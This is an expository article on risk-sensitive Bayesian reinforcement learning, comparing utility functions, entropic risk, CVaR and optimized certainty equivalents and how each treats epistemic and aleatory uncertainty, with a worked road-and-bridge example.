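# Utility functions and risk measures in reinforcement learning when the environment is uncertain

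## Returns, beliefs and two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the software that steers a robot or trades a stock, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The usual aim is to earn as much reward as possible on average. An average does not reflect spread, so a sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing come out the same, though many designers would not want their system to treat them the same. When the agent does not know how its environment works, part of the spread comes from the agent's ignorance. The designer then also has to decide whether that ignorance should count against an unfamiliar option, count in its favour or make no difference. A utility function, which turns each possible total of rewards into a score before averaging, is one way to express this decision. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis,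 2019) builds a framework for learning agents around utility functions.

### The environment and the return

Most work in the field describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for taking that action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The letter μ stands for a particular MDP. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one run from start to finish.

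The return R is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later adds 8.1 to the return. Setting γ = 1, which is common when episodes are short, makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

Transitions are random, so the same policy in the same environment can produce different returns. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the standard goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return, E[R | μ, π].

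An agent that knows μ can find this policy without trying every policy in turn. Write V(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The Bellman equation links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

The sum runs over all next states s′. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 immediately, then leads with probability 0.8 to a state with value 10 and otherwise to a state with value 0. With γ = 0.9, the action's value is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Dynamic programming solves for these values, for instance by starting from guesses and repeatedly applying the equation to every state until the values stop changing. This works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the agent needs only one number per state.

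### Belief and its revision

A learning agent usually does not know μ. In the Bayesian version of the problem it holds a belief ξ, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and revises that belief by Bayes' rule. When action a in state s produces reward r and next state s′, the new probability of each candidate is

new ξ(μ) = ξ(μ) P(s′, r | s, a, μ) / Σ ξ(μ′) P(s′, r | s, a, μ′)

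with the sum over all candidates μ′. Environments that made the observation likely gain probability at the expense of the rest. Dimitrakakis and Ortner (2023), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent's policy drops out of this calculation. The chance that the agent would choose action a is the same whichever environment it is in, so it cancels. The policy does decide which observations come in at all, and that turns out to matter a great deal.

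There are infinitely many possible sets of transition probabilities, so listing them is often impractical. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual solution, the Dirichlet distribution, which reduces the belief to a table of counts. For example, a robot in a corridor may have a "forward" command that can move it ahead, leave it where it is or make it slip back. Starting counts of (1, 1, 1) give each result a probability of 1/3. One successful move raises the counts to (2, 1, 1) and the predicted chance of success to 2/4. Nine more attempts, with six successes, two stalls and one slip, bring the counts to (8, 3, 2) and the prediction to 8/13, or about 0.62.

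The robot has succeeded in seven of ten attempts, but the starting counts act like three imaginary observations and pull the estimate below 0.7. If the designer had started from (10, 10, 10), the same ten attempts would have given a prediction of 17/40, or about 0.43. The agent's early predictions therefore depend heavily on the starting counts its designer chose.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that remains even when the agent knows the environment completely. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which environment the agent is in, and data can reduce it. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. An agent flips the coin repeatedly to learn p, the coin's probability of heads. The agent's belief about p approaches the true value as the flips accumulate, but the next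 flip remains just as random.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can move. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of the next flip then splits into two parts:

variance of next flip = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) measures the spread of the agent's belief about the bias, which is epistemic uncertainty. E[p(1 − p)] is the variance of a single flip averaged over that belief, which is aleatory uncertainty. The figures below are for an agent that starts out treating every bias as equally likely.

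| Flips seen | Heads | Estimate of p | Epistemic part | Aleatory part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.019 | 0.224 | 0.243 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.0002 | 0.2398 | 0.2400 |

A thousand flips cut the epistemic part by a factor of nearly 350 and hardly touch the total.

The aleatory column also changes, even though the coin does not, because its entries are the agent's estimates of the randomness, and early estimates can be well off. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes this objection to a popular version of the split that uses entropy instead of variance. It argues more broadly that machine-learning researchers use the two words for several distinct quantities. The criticism seems fair, but it has less force when a model specifies its candidate environments, because "random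 given μ" and "unsure about μ" then have definite meanings, at least relative to that model.

The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Dimitrakakis and Ortner regard a coin toss as a deterministic process that looks random only because nobody can track the dynamics. With a good enough camera and a physics engine, some of the aleatory uncertainty would become epistemic.

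Whether data reduces epistemic uncertainty also depends on which data the agent collects. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with one hidden bit and two places to observe. At the first place, every observation is a fair coin flip independent of the bit, so even a million samples leave the agent's uncertainty about the bit unchanged. At the second, a single observation reveals it. This matters in practice for a learner that chooses its own actions, because it will never find out the bit if its policy never visits the second place.

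The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty does not always matter for decisions. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. If that person must bet immediately, the source of the uncertainty makes no difference. It matters if they have time to consult a dictionary first, because that would resolve their uncertainty about the word but not about the coin.

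In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, found no general definition of risk, and proposed one. In their scheme, only the risk that comes from unexplored parts of the environment can disappear as the agent learns. An agent in a deterministic world may fall into a hole once and then always avoid it, but if the ground is slippery, it may fall again even though it knows about the hole.

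### Planning to learn

A risk-neutral agent, one whose objective is the plain average, looks for the policy with the highest expected return under its belief:

max over π of { Σ ξ(μ) E[R | μ, π] }

The sum runs over the candidate environments and becomes an integral when they form a continuum. The problem is harder than the known-environment one because π must now range over policies that respond to everything the agent has seen so far.

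Dimitrakakis and Ortner show why with a small example. There are two buttons and two possible environments. In the first environment, only the first button gives a reward of 1, and in the second, only the second button does. Suppose the agent assigns the first environment a probability of 0.7 and has ten presses. The best policy that ignores history is to press the first button every time, which has an expected return of 10 × 0.7 = 7. Under an adaptive policy, the agent presses the first button once, sees whether it gave a reward, and then keeps pressing the button that gives the reward. The expected return is 0.7 + 9 = 9.7.

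The agent in that example gives up nothing to get information, since it would have pressed the first button anyway. More often it has to sacrifice some reward. The same book describes a visitor who has found a decent restaurant and hears that another may be better. On the last night of the holiday, the known restaurant is probably the wiser choice. On the first night, the new one is worth trying, because a bad meal spoils only one evening, while a good one improves all the evenings that remain. This is the exploration-exploitation trade-off, and the better choice can change with the number of nights left.

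The Bayes-adaptive problem builds the trade-off into the state. Its states are pairs (s, ξ), a physical state together with the current belief, and each action leads to a new pair. For the corridor robot, a state is a position plus a table of counts. The Bellman equation then applies to pairs:

V(s, ξ) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, ξ) V(s′, ξ′) }

Here P(s′ | s, a, ξ) is the transition probability averaged over the belief, and ξ′ is the belief after the agent observes s′. An action that gives the agent useful information leads to pairs with higher values, so the equation includes the value of that information without a separate bonus. A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal.

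The number of reachable pairs of physical state and belief can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|ᵗ pairs after t steps when every state can lead to every other, where |S| is the number of physical states, so ten states and ten steps give ten billion pairs. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, therefore call exact Bayesian planning typically intractable. Their algorithm plans in the average of the candidate environments and holds the belief fixed while it plans, as if the agent would learn nothing more. This ignores the value of information, so they mix a reward for epistemic uncertainty into the ordinary reward. Some such correction seems necessary. Dimitrakakis and Ortner give a case in which the average of two environments is one that the agent knows to be impossible, and the best policy for that average is wrong for the real problem however long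 the agent acts.

Regret measures what learning costs. Let V(μ) be the expected return of the best policy in the true environment μ, and V(μ, πₖ) the expected return there of the policy that the agent follows in episode k. After N episodes,

regret = Σ [ V(μ) − V(μ, πₖ) ], for k = 1 to N

Even a Bayes-optimal agent normally has some regret. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who brakes a few times on an unfamiliar track to find out how slippery it is, and so loses time on the first run.

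Bayesian regret is regret averaged over the environments in the belief. For a risk-neutral agent, the policy that minimises Bayesian regret also maximises expected return, because the V(μ) terms do not depend on what the agent does. Regret is measured in returns, not utilities, so an agent with a curved utility function may prefer a policy with more regret if it has higher expected utility. A Bayes-optimal policy can still perform poorly in the environment the agent actually faces. As Bickford Smith and colleagues stress, "Bayes-optimal" describes the best action given a belief and implies nothing about whether the belief is accurate.

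### A road and a bridge

We can use one example to compare the different ways of handling risk. On each trip, an agent chooses between two routes. The safe road always returns 5. The bridge returns 10 in environment A and 0 in environment B. The agent believes that it is in A with probability 0.6 and in B with probability 0.4. Each route's return is fixed once the environment is known, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. The environment stays the same from trip to trip, so a single bridge crossing reveals it and moves the agent's probability for A to 1 or 0. Taking the safe road, however many times, leaves that probability at 0.6 because the return is the same in both environments.

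Suppose instead that the agent knows its environment perfectly, and that each crossing of the bridge returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, independently of every earlier crossing. All the uncertainty is now aleatory, and the agent learns nothing from one crossing about the next. A single crossing is the same gamble whether the agent is ignorant of its environment or knows it to be random, with a mean return of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

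## How a utility function becomes a risk measure

An agent that chooses by the average crosses the bridge, because the bridge's average is 6 and the road's is 5. A cautious agent might take the road and be just as rational. In expected utility theory, both agents choose the option with the highest expected utility, E[U(R)], and differ only in their utility function U.

### Four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this rule follows from four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. Abram Demski, writing for the Alignment Forum, lists them:

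- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is and for any p above zero.

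An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function U. Only the shape of U matters, so replacing U with 3U + 7 changes none of the agent's choices.

Independence is the contested condition. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three relatively uncontroversial and attributes most of the theorem's structure to this one. Independence makes the value of a gamble a probability-weighted sum. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), one of the most popular risk measures in reinforcement learning, violates independence.

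The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances, while other theorists take them to be degrees of belief. The formula is the same either way, so an agent can apply it to a belief over environments as well as to a coin toss.

### Certainty equivalents

An expected utility has no natural unit, which makes it hard to interpret. The certainty equivalent converts it back into a return:

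CE = U⁻¹( E[U(R)] )

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure return that the agent values as much as the gamble. With U(x) = √x, the bridge has an expected utility of 0.6 × √10 = 1.90, and squaring that gives a certainty equivalent of 3.6, so the agent prefers the road. With U(x) = x², the expected utility is 0.6 × 100 = 60 and the certainty equivalent is √60, or 7.75, so this agent would choose the bridge over a sure return of 7.

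Jensen's inequality explains the pattern. Draw a straight line between two points on the graph of a concave function, such as the square root. The line lies below the curve. Its height above the mean return is the average utility of the gamble, and the curve's height there is the utility of getting the mean for sure, so

E[U(R)] ≤ U(E[R])

Applying U⁻¹ to both sides gives CE ≤ E[R], so a concave U makes the agent cautious. For a convex U, the line lies above the curve, the inequality reverses, and the agent will give up some expected return to take a gamble. O'Donoghue describes this certainty equivalent as optimistic because it is never below the mean.

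Square-root and logarithmic utilities are standard in economics but awkward in reinforcement learning, where returns can be negative. A robot that receives a small negative reward at every step may never have a positive return, and neither function is defined for negative numbers. The function x² is defined for them, but it falls as x rises towards zero, so it ranks −10 above −5. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis avoid power and logarithmic utilities for this reason. The logarithm is also minus infinity at a return of zero, so an agent with log utility gives the bridge a certainty equivalent of 0 even if environment B has a probability of one in a million.

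Investors seldom have this problem because they apply utility to wealth, which normally stays positive. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses X^(1−k)/(1−k) for an investor with wealth X, and log X when k = 1. These functions also make choices depend on the starting point. Adding 100 to every return in the example makes the square-root agent value the bridge at 105.9 and the road at 105, so it now crosses the bridge. That change may be sensible for someone who has become richer, but it is less sensible for a learning agent whose designer chose the zero point of the reward scale arbitrarily.

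### Entropic risk

Exponential utility avoids both problems:

U(x) = e^(βx) / β

Its slope, e^(βx), is positive for every x, so a higher return always has a higher utility. The function is concave when β is negative and convex when β is positive. To find the certainty equivalent m, set U(m) equal to the expected utility:

e^(βm) / β = E[e^(βR)] / β

m = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

This certainty equivalent is the entropic risk, which Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use as their objective. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, derive it the same way but use a positive β to represent caution. They note that the field has no agreed sign convention, so a reader has to check which one each paper uses.

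Expanding the exponential and then the logarithm shows what entropic risk measures. For small β,

E[exp(βR)] = 1 + βE[R] + (β²/2)E[R²] + …

Since log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …, the terms in β² combine into (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²), which is half of β² times the variance. Dividing by β gives

entropic risk = E[R] + (β/2)Var[R] + (β²/6)E[(R − E[R])³] + …

A negative β therefore penalises variance, and a positive β rewards it. The next term depends on the distribution's skew, which describes whether its long tail is on the good or the bad side.

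The entropic value of the bridge is (1/β) log(0.6e^(10β) + 0.4). At β = −0.5, e^(10β) is 0.0067, so the sum in brackets is 0.404. Its logarithm is −0.906, and dividing by −0.5 gives 1.81. The variance of the return is 24, so the mean and variance terms alone add up to 6 + 12β.

| β | Entropic value of the bridge | Mean and variance terms only | Choice under entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.81 | 0.00 | road |
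| −0.05 | 5.39 | 5.40 | bridge |
| 0 (limit) | 6.00 | 6.00 | bridge |
| 0.5 | 8.99 | 12.00 | bridge |

The approximation is very accurate at −0.05 but fails badly at 0.5, where it values the bridge above the best return the bridge can give. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) similarly argues that mean-variance objectives fail to produce distinctly risk-aware policies at moderate risk aversion because they drop the higher-order terms. However, the mean and variance terms give the exact value when the gamble follows a normal distribution, as Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Monotone Additive Statistics*.

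The agent switches from road to bridge where the two values are equal. Setting the entropic value to 5 and writing x = e^(5β) gives

0.6x² + 0.4 = x

0.6(x − 1)(x − 2/3) = 0

The root x = 1 corresponds to β = 0, which is not a true solution because the entropic value there is 6. The other root gives β = ln(2/3)/5, or about −0.081. An agent takes the road if its β is below this value and crosses the bridge otherwise.

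As β goes to −∞, the smallest return dominates E[exp(βR)] and the entropic value approaches the worst case, here 0. As β goes to +∞, the value approaches the best case, 10. Near either limit, an agent responds only to the worst or best possible return, however unlikely it is.

### Why exponential utility is special

Suppose there is a second bridge in another city, with the same odds but an environment that is independent of the first. For independent returns X and Y,

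E[exp(β(X + Y))] = E[exp(βX)] × E[exp(βY)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the entropic value of both crossings is the sum of their separate values. At β = −0.05, one bridge has a value of 5.39 and two independent bridges have a value of 10.77, which differs from 2 × 5.39 only because of rounding.

Among utility functions, only the linear and exponential ones have this property. To see why, suppose certainty equivalents always add for independent gambles. A sure amount c is independent of everything, so adding c to every option raises every certainty equivalent by c and leaves the agent's ranking unchanged. The functions U(x) and U(x + c) therefore rank all gambles identically, which is possible only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other:

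U(x + c) = a(c)U(x) + d(c)

Differentiating with respect to x gives U′(x + c) = a(c)U′(x), so moving along the curve by c multiplies its slope by a factor that depends only on c. A smooth function with this property has slope U′(x) = ke^(βx). If β = 0, U is linear. Otherwise, it is exponential.

O'Donoghue wants additivity because certainty equivalents that add can satisfy something close to the Bellman equation. Mu and colleagues stress that it lets an agent with exponential utility evaluate a gamble without knowing what unrelated risks it already faces.

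They also proved that once the agent gives up expected utility, any weighted average of entropic values for different β also adds, and that no other measure both adds and ranks better gambles higher. For example, an agent could average the bridge's values at β = −0.5 and β = 0.5 to get 5.40, a rule that no single utility function produces.

Additivity requires independence, which often fails when the environment is unknown. Suppose the agent commits to crossing the same bridge twice. The same unknown environment determines the outcome of both crossings, so the total is either 20 or 0. At β = −0.05, the value of this gamble is 9.54, compared with 10.77 if the crossings were independent.

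### Value at risk and CVaR

Many designers care mainly about bad outcomes and would rather specify a percentage than a utility function. Value at risk, or VaR, is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) defines it as the smallest x for which the probability of a return no higher than x exceeds α. For the bridge, VaR is 0 when α is below 0.4 and 10 when α is 0.4 or higher. VaR does not depend on how far below it the worse returns fall.

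CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α. When α ends partway through a group of equal outcomes, the average includes only the share needed to fill the fraction. For the bridge, the worst 0.4 of outcomes are zeros and the remaining α − 0.4 are tens, so for any α of at least 0.4,

CVaR = [0.4 × 0 + (α − 0.4) × 10] / α = 10 − 4/α

At α = 0.5, the bridge's CVaR is therefore 2, so the agent takes the road. The bridge's CVaR, 10 − 4/α, equals the road's value of 5 at α = 0.8, and the agent takes the bridge when α is higher. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean.

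It is tempting to look for the utility function behind CVaR. Street (2009), in *On the Conditional Value-at-Risk Probability-dependent Utility Function*, found one, but it changes with the gamble. Write q for the gamble's VaR. Then CVaR is the expected value of

U(r) = q − max(q − r, 0)/α

This function is flat above q and has slope 1/α below it. At α = 0.5, q is 10 for the bridge and 5 for the road. A return of 5 therefore scores 5 on the road's function but would score 0 on the bridge's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the same function for every gamble.

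Independence is the axiom that CVaR violates. The agent with α = 0.5 values the road at 5 and the bridge at 2. Now a fair coin decides whether it receives a free 10 or has to make the trip. If the agent plans to use the road, every return in the worst half is 5, so the CVaR is 5. If it plans to use the bridge, the return is 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8, so the worst half averages (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 6. The agent now prefers the bridge, although the coin affects both plans in the same way.

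The reversal makes the agent abandon its own plan. Before the toss it plans to cross the bridge, but if the coin sends it on the trip, it faces the original choice again and takes the road. Defenders of the independence axiom argue that others can exploit an agent like this, but people often violate the axiom too. Street connects CVaR to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people's answers fit no utility function.

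CVaR satisfies a different set of axioms. EconPort (2006), an economics teaching site, describes the "dual theory" of the economist Menahem Yaari. This theory replaces independence with a similar condition on returns, and it transforms the probabilities instead of the outcomes. At α = 0.5, CVaR treats the bridge's 0.6 chance of a 10 as a 0.2 chance, and 0.2 × 10 is 2.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

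An extra variable brings CVaR back within reach of ordinary utility functions. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, returned to an idea they had introduced in 1986, the optimized certainty equivalent (OCE):

OCE(R) = max over b of { b + E[U(R − b)] }

This can be read as an advance. The agent takes a sure amount b now, subtracts it from the uncertain return, and applies U to the remainder, which may be negative. It chooses b to maximize the sum of b and the expected utility of the remainder. U must be concave and non-decreasing, with U(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero. If U has a corner at zero, 1 must lie between the slopes on either side.

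Different choices of U generate familiar risk measures, as described in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026).

| Risk measure | Utility U(t) that generates it |
|---|---|
| Mean, E[R] | t |
| CVaR at level α | t/α for t < 0, and 0 otherwise |
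| w × mean + (1 − w) × CVaR | [w + (1 − w)/α]t for t < 0, and wt otherwise |
| Entropic risk, β < 0 | (e^(βt) − 1)/β |
| Mean-variance, E[R] − c Var[R] | t − ct² up to t = 1/(2c), and 1/(4c) beyond |

The entropic row follows from setting the derivative with respect to b to zero, which gives E[exp(β(R − b))] = 1, so b = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]. At that b the expected utility term is zero, so the OCE equals b. This applies only to the risk-averse half of the entropic family, where β is negative. With a positive β, U is convex and the expression grows without limit as b increases.

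For the bridge's CVaR at α = 0.5, any b between 0 and 10 gives a shortfall of b with probability 0.4, so the expression is b − 0.4b/0.5 = 0.2b. It peaks at 2 when b = 10 and falls beyond that. The best b is the bridge's VaR, which is why Street's function has its kink there.

For any fixed b, the expression in braces is the expected value of a fixed function of the return. The agent can therefore solve an ordinary expected-utility problem for each b and keep the best result. Within an episode, it also has to track how much of b its rewards have covered so far. This adds a variable to the state, so computing a policy takes more computation.

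The measure generated in the mean-variance row equals E[R] − c Var[R] only if the return never exceeds its mean by more than 1/(2c). For the bridge, c can therefore be at most 1/8. At c = 0.5, the formula gives 6 − 12 = −6, so an agent that used it would prefer a sure 0 to a bridge that never returns less than 0. The OCE at the same c is 0.75, because the flat part of the utility function prevents the agent from penalizing very good returns.

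Utility-based shortfall is another way to turn a utility function into a risk measure, and it accepts convex functions too. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the largest amount m that the agent can subtract from the return R while keeping E[U(R − m)] at or above a chosen level. Suppose that level is zero and U has slope 0.5 for gains and 1.5 for losses. The bridge's value then solves 0.6 × 0.5 × (10 − m) = 0.4 × 1.5 × m, which gives m = 3.33. If the utility is instead (e^(βt) − 1)/β, with β positive or negative, the result is entropic risk again.

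### Coherence

Researchers in finance compare risk measures by their properties. A measure ρ, with higher values being better, is coherent if it has these four:

- Monotonicity: if X never returns more than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any sure amount c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(cX) = cρ(X) for any c > 0.
- Superadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two gambles never makes them worse.

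Papers that measure losses reverse some of these signs and call the last property subadditivity. A convex risk measure needs only the first two properties and a weaker form of the others, which requires a stake split between two gambles to be worth at least the weighted average of their values. Ben-Tal and Teboulle showed that every OCE becomes a convex risk measure when its sign is flipped to measure risk instead of value.

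| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Homogeneous | Superadditive | Favours splitting a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic, β < 0 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Entropic, β > 0 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| E[R] − c Var[R] | no | yes | no | no | yes |

The two independent bridges show that VaR is not superadditive. At α = 0.5, each has a VaR of 10. Their total is 0 with probability 0.16, 10 with probability 0.48 and 20 with probability 0.36, so its VaR is also 10, whereas superadditivity requires at least 20. An agent that used VaR would therefore assign no value to the second bridge. The worst-half CVaR is 2 for each bridge and 6.8 for the total, which is more than the sum of 4 that superadditivity requires.

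Entropic risk is convex but not coherent under the usual definition, because it is not homogeneous, although Mu and colleagues call it a standard example of a coherent measure. Few OCEs are coherent. Mortensen and Talebi cite a theorem of Ben-Tal and Teboulle about utilities that are finite everywhere and satisfy U(t) < t except at zero. Under the theorem, such a utility gives a coherent measure exactly when it consists of two straight lines meeting at zero, with a slope above 1 for losses and a slope of at least 0 but below 1 for gains. CVaR with α below 1 is the case where the slope for gains is 0.

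Homogeneity matters when the stakes change. If every return in the example is multiplied by ten, the road returns 50 and the bridge returns 100 or 0. An agent that uses CVaR still switches at α = 0.8. For entropic risk, the switching point moves from β = −0.081 to β = −0.0081. The agent with β = −0.05, which used to cross the bridge, now values it at 18.1 and takes the road. If the larger numbers represent larger real stakes, this may be what the designer wants, since many people would bet ten euros on odds they would refuse for ten thousand. But if the designer has only changed the units of reward, the agent's behaviour has changed for no good reason, and the designer has to divide β by ten to restore it.

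## Applying the utility to returns, to environments or to both

The risk measures described so far start from a single distribution of returns. An agent that does not know its environment has a separate distribution for each candidate environment. It can apply its utility function to every individual return, or it can average the returns within each environment and apply the function to those averages. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis define both versions and argue for using the averages.

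### Two objectives

We can call the two versions the return objective and the environment objective. The return objective is

max over π of { Σ ξ(μ) E[U(R) | μ, π] }

and the environment objective is

max over π of { Σ ξ(μ) U(E[R | μ, π]) }

The 2019 preprint misprints the environment objective, writing the expectation inside U as an average over the whole belief. That average is the same for every μ, so the agent would be risk-neutral. Later equations in the preprint use the expectation within a single environment, as above, and so does Eriksson (2022) in *Risk-Averse Decision-Making under Parametric Uncertainty*.

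If U is linear, both objectives reduce to the expected return. With exponential utility, each has an entropic form that we can expand for small β as before. For the return objective,

(1/β) log Σ ξ(μ) E[exp(βR) | μ] = E[R] + (β/2) Var[R] + …

For the environment objective, E[R | μ] takes the place of R. It is a random quantity too, because μ is uncertain:

(1/β) log Σ ξ(μ) exp(β E[R | μ]) = E[R] + (β/2) Var(E[R | μ]) + …

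As with the biased coin, the total variance splits into an aleatory part and an epistemic part:

Var[R] = Σ ξ(μ) Var[R | μ] + Var(E[R | μ])

With a negative β, the return objective penalises both parts at the same rate, while the environment objective penalises only the epistemic part.

The expansion shows that the return objective is as sensitive to ignorance about the environment as it is to randomness within environments, and does not distinguish between the two. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis are therefore wrong to describe it as sensitive only to the randomness.

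### Three bridges

The road and the bridge illustrate the difference. We call the bridge whose return depends only on the environment "unknown" and the one with known odds "random". A third, "mixed" bridge returns 10 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.15 in B, so its overall chance of returning 10 is also 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

All three bridges have the same distribution of returns for a single crossing, with mean 6 and variance 24. The table gives their entropic values at β = −0.1, where the road is still worth 5.

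| Bridge | Variance of expected return across environments | Return objective | Environment objective | β below which the environment objective favours the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 24 | 4.77 | 4.77 | −0.081 |
| Mixed | 13.5 | 4.77 | 5.31 | −0.145 |
| Random | 0 | 4.77 | 6.00 | none |

The return objective gives the bridges the same value in a single episode, so an agent that uses it takes the road in all three cases. Under the environment objective, the agent avoids only the unknown bridge. It treats the random bridge as a sure 6 and crosses it at every β, however negative.

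Over several trips, the return objective does distinguish the unknown bridge from the random one, because the agent can learn about the unknown bridge. Suppose the agent has two trips and adds up their returns. It can cross the unknown bridge once, then cross again if that went well and take the road otherwise. The total is then 20 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, which has an entropic value of 11.28 at β = −0.1. Two trips on the road are worth 10, and two crossings of the random bridge are worth 9.54. So a cautious agent that refuses the unknown bridge when it has one trip will try it when it has two, but will still avoid the random bridge.

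### The case for each objective

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis consider epistemic risk more relevant to reinforcement learning. Their example is autonomous driving, where they regard the systems as nearly deterministic and attribute most uncertainty to missing information.

Another advantage of the environment objective is that the agent becomes less cautious as it learns. Once the agent is certain which environment it is in, the objective equals E[R | μ] for any β, and the agent follows the ordinary optimal policy. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in a method that applies a risk measure to an environment's unknown parameters. The method tends to underestimate values, more so with greater risk aversion and less so with more data. By contrast, an agent using the return objective remains cautious about the random bridge however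 well it knows the odds.

The two kinds of uncertainty also differ under repetition. If the designer cares about the total return over many episodes, aleatory risk in each episode matters much less, because good and bad luck largely cancel. A hundred crossings of the random bridge return 600 on average, with a standard deviation of only 49. A policy that commits to a hundred crossings of the unknown bridge returns either 1,000 or 0.

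But sometimes each episode matters by itself. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of an automated taxi that chooses a route without knowing the day's traffic. The uncertainty about traffic is epistemic, since the taxi learns during the day which roads are busy, while traffic lights and pedestrian crossings add aleatory delays. The worst journeys result from both, and a delay matters to the passenger regardless of its source.

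*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) illustrates the need for both kinds of caution with a simulated car that plans a route from a fixed dataset. A shortcut crosses a hazard that appears only a few times in the data. The car chooses its route using CVaR and a set of plausible distributions for the hazard. With few observations, it avoids the shortcut because the level of danger is uncertain. It still avoids the shortcut when there are enough observations to establish the crash probability, because CVaR gives weight to the crashes. A car that used CVaR with a single best estimate was unsafe until it had enough observations of the hazard. An agent with the environment objective could fail once the crash probability was established, because it would then take the shortcut whenever the average return was higher.

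The environment objective also depends on whether the designer models an unknown as chance within one environment or as a difference between environments. Suppose the bridge is a drawbridge that opens on a timetable the agent has never seen. One designer models the opening as random, and another lists the possible timetables as candidate environments. For a single crossing at β = −0.5, the bridge's value under the environment objective is 6 in the first model and 1.81 in the second, if the timetable fully determines whether the agent gets across. The return objective gives 1.81 in both.

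I find this the most serious practical difficulty with the environment objective, because

 designers often choose between such models for convenience, and here that choice sets how cautious the agent is.

### Smooth ambiguity

Economists had developed a more general version of both objectives fourteen years earlier, to explain a puzzle about betting. The puzzle comes from an experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, and *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2019) describes a variant. Two urns each hold 100 balls, red or black. Urn A has 50 of each, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A bet pays 100 euros if the ball drawn is black. Most people prefer to bet on urn A, although they have no reason to think black less likely in urn B. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

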